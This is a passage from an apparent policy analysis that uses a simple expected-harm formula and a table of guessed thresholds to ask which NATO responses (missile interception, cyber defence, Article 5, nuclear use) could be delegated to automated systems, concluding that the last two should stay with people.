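A well-tested system would still act on some false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on two kinds of harm. Let L be the harm from waiting for people to decide when the attack is real, and H the harm from responding when it is not. If the probability of a real attack is p, waiting causes an expected harm of pL, and responding at once causes an expected harm of (1 − p)H. An automatic response is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)H, which means when:

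p > H ÷ (H + L)

The comparisons of harm in this table are guesses, but they show how much the required certainty can vary.

| Automatic response | Harm of a mistaken response, compared with the harm of waiting | Probability of a real attack needed |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a missile | 1/200 as great | about 0.5% |
| Disconnecting one of NATO's computer networks | 1/20 as great | about 5% |
| Invoking Article 5 | 50 times as great | about 98% |
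| Launching a nuclear weapon | 1,000 times as great | about 99.9% |

In the earlier example, the chance that an attack alarm was real was about 1 percent in a calm week and 91 percent in a tense one. With those odds, firing an automatic interceptor would be worthwhile in either week, but disconnecting a network would be worthwhile only in the tense one. The alarm would not justify either of the last two responses in either week. The formula assumes that people who wait always decide correctly. If they often decided wrongly, the case for automation would be stronger.

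**Missile defence** is the most plausible candidate for delegation. The task is narrow, armed forces can test the system, and even a ten-minute delay could lead to many deaths. Jeroen van der Vlugt, the Dutch defence ministry's chief information officer, said in Paris that AI's speed raises the question of whether a human in the loop improves such decisions. But a mistaken shot near a busy airport could kill hundreds of people, so the harm would not always be as small as assumed in the table. Allies could limit automatic fire to ballistic missiles, whose speed and path are unlike an airliner's, and keep a person in charge of shooting at aircraft. The software would then have a very small decisional role, within limits that the governments had chosen.

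Allies could plausibly delegate **cyber defence** to software, as long as it acts only on NATO's own networks. Attacks are common enough to provide plenty of test data, and engineers can usually reconnect a computer disconnected by mistake. Each Ally would have to decide whether to allow this on its national networks.

Attacking the intruder's computers could escalate the conflict. In the Atlantic Council's workshop, experts in Washington considered how NATO should respond to a large attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region, and ranked the options by how likely they were to cause escalation. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by physical strikes, then cyber operations, and then directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The participants did not represent the 32 governments, and another group might have chosen a different order. But they ranked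 cyber operations after physical strikes, which is a reason to keep automatic cyber defence separate from retaliation.

**Invoking Article 5** fails nearly every test. To decide whether an armed attack has taken place, the Allies may have to judge who was responsible and what they intended. They have invoked the article only once, so engineers have almost nothing to test a system on. Automatic invocation would also bring little benefit, because forces can defend themselves under existing rules while the Council meets, and each government would still have to decide what help to send. Much of an invocation's value lies in showing that 32 governments have chosen to stand by the victim, and a program's decision could not show that. Software would be more useful for calling an emergency meeting and sending every government the same evidence as soon as a trigger was met.

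**Nuclear use** is the least plausible decision to delegate. The 1965 arrangement is a precedent for bypassing an Ally's approval, but it gave the judgement to a military commander. The nuclear-armed Allies have since promised to keep people in control, and nobody can reverse a mistaken launch. The workshop participants considered using a nuclear weapon for its electromagnetic pulse, which can disable electronics over a wide area. They judged this highly escalatory and politically unacceptable, even to repel an attack over NATO territory. Allied governments that shared this view would have little reason to authorise such a strike in advance, whether by a commander or a computer.
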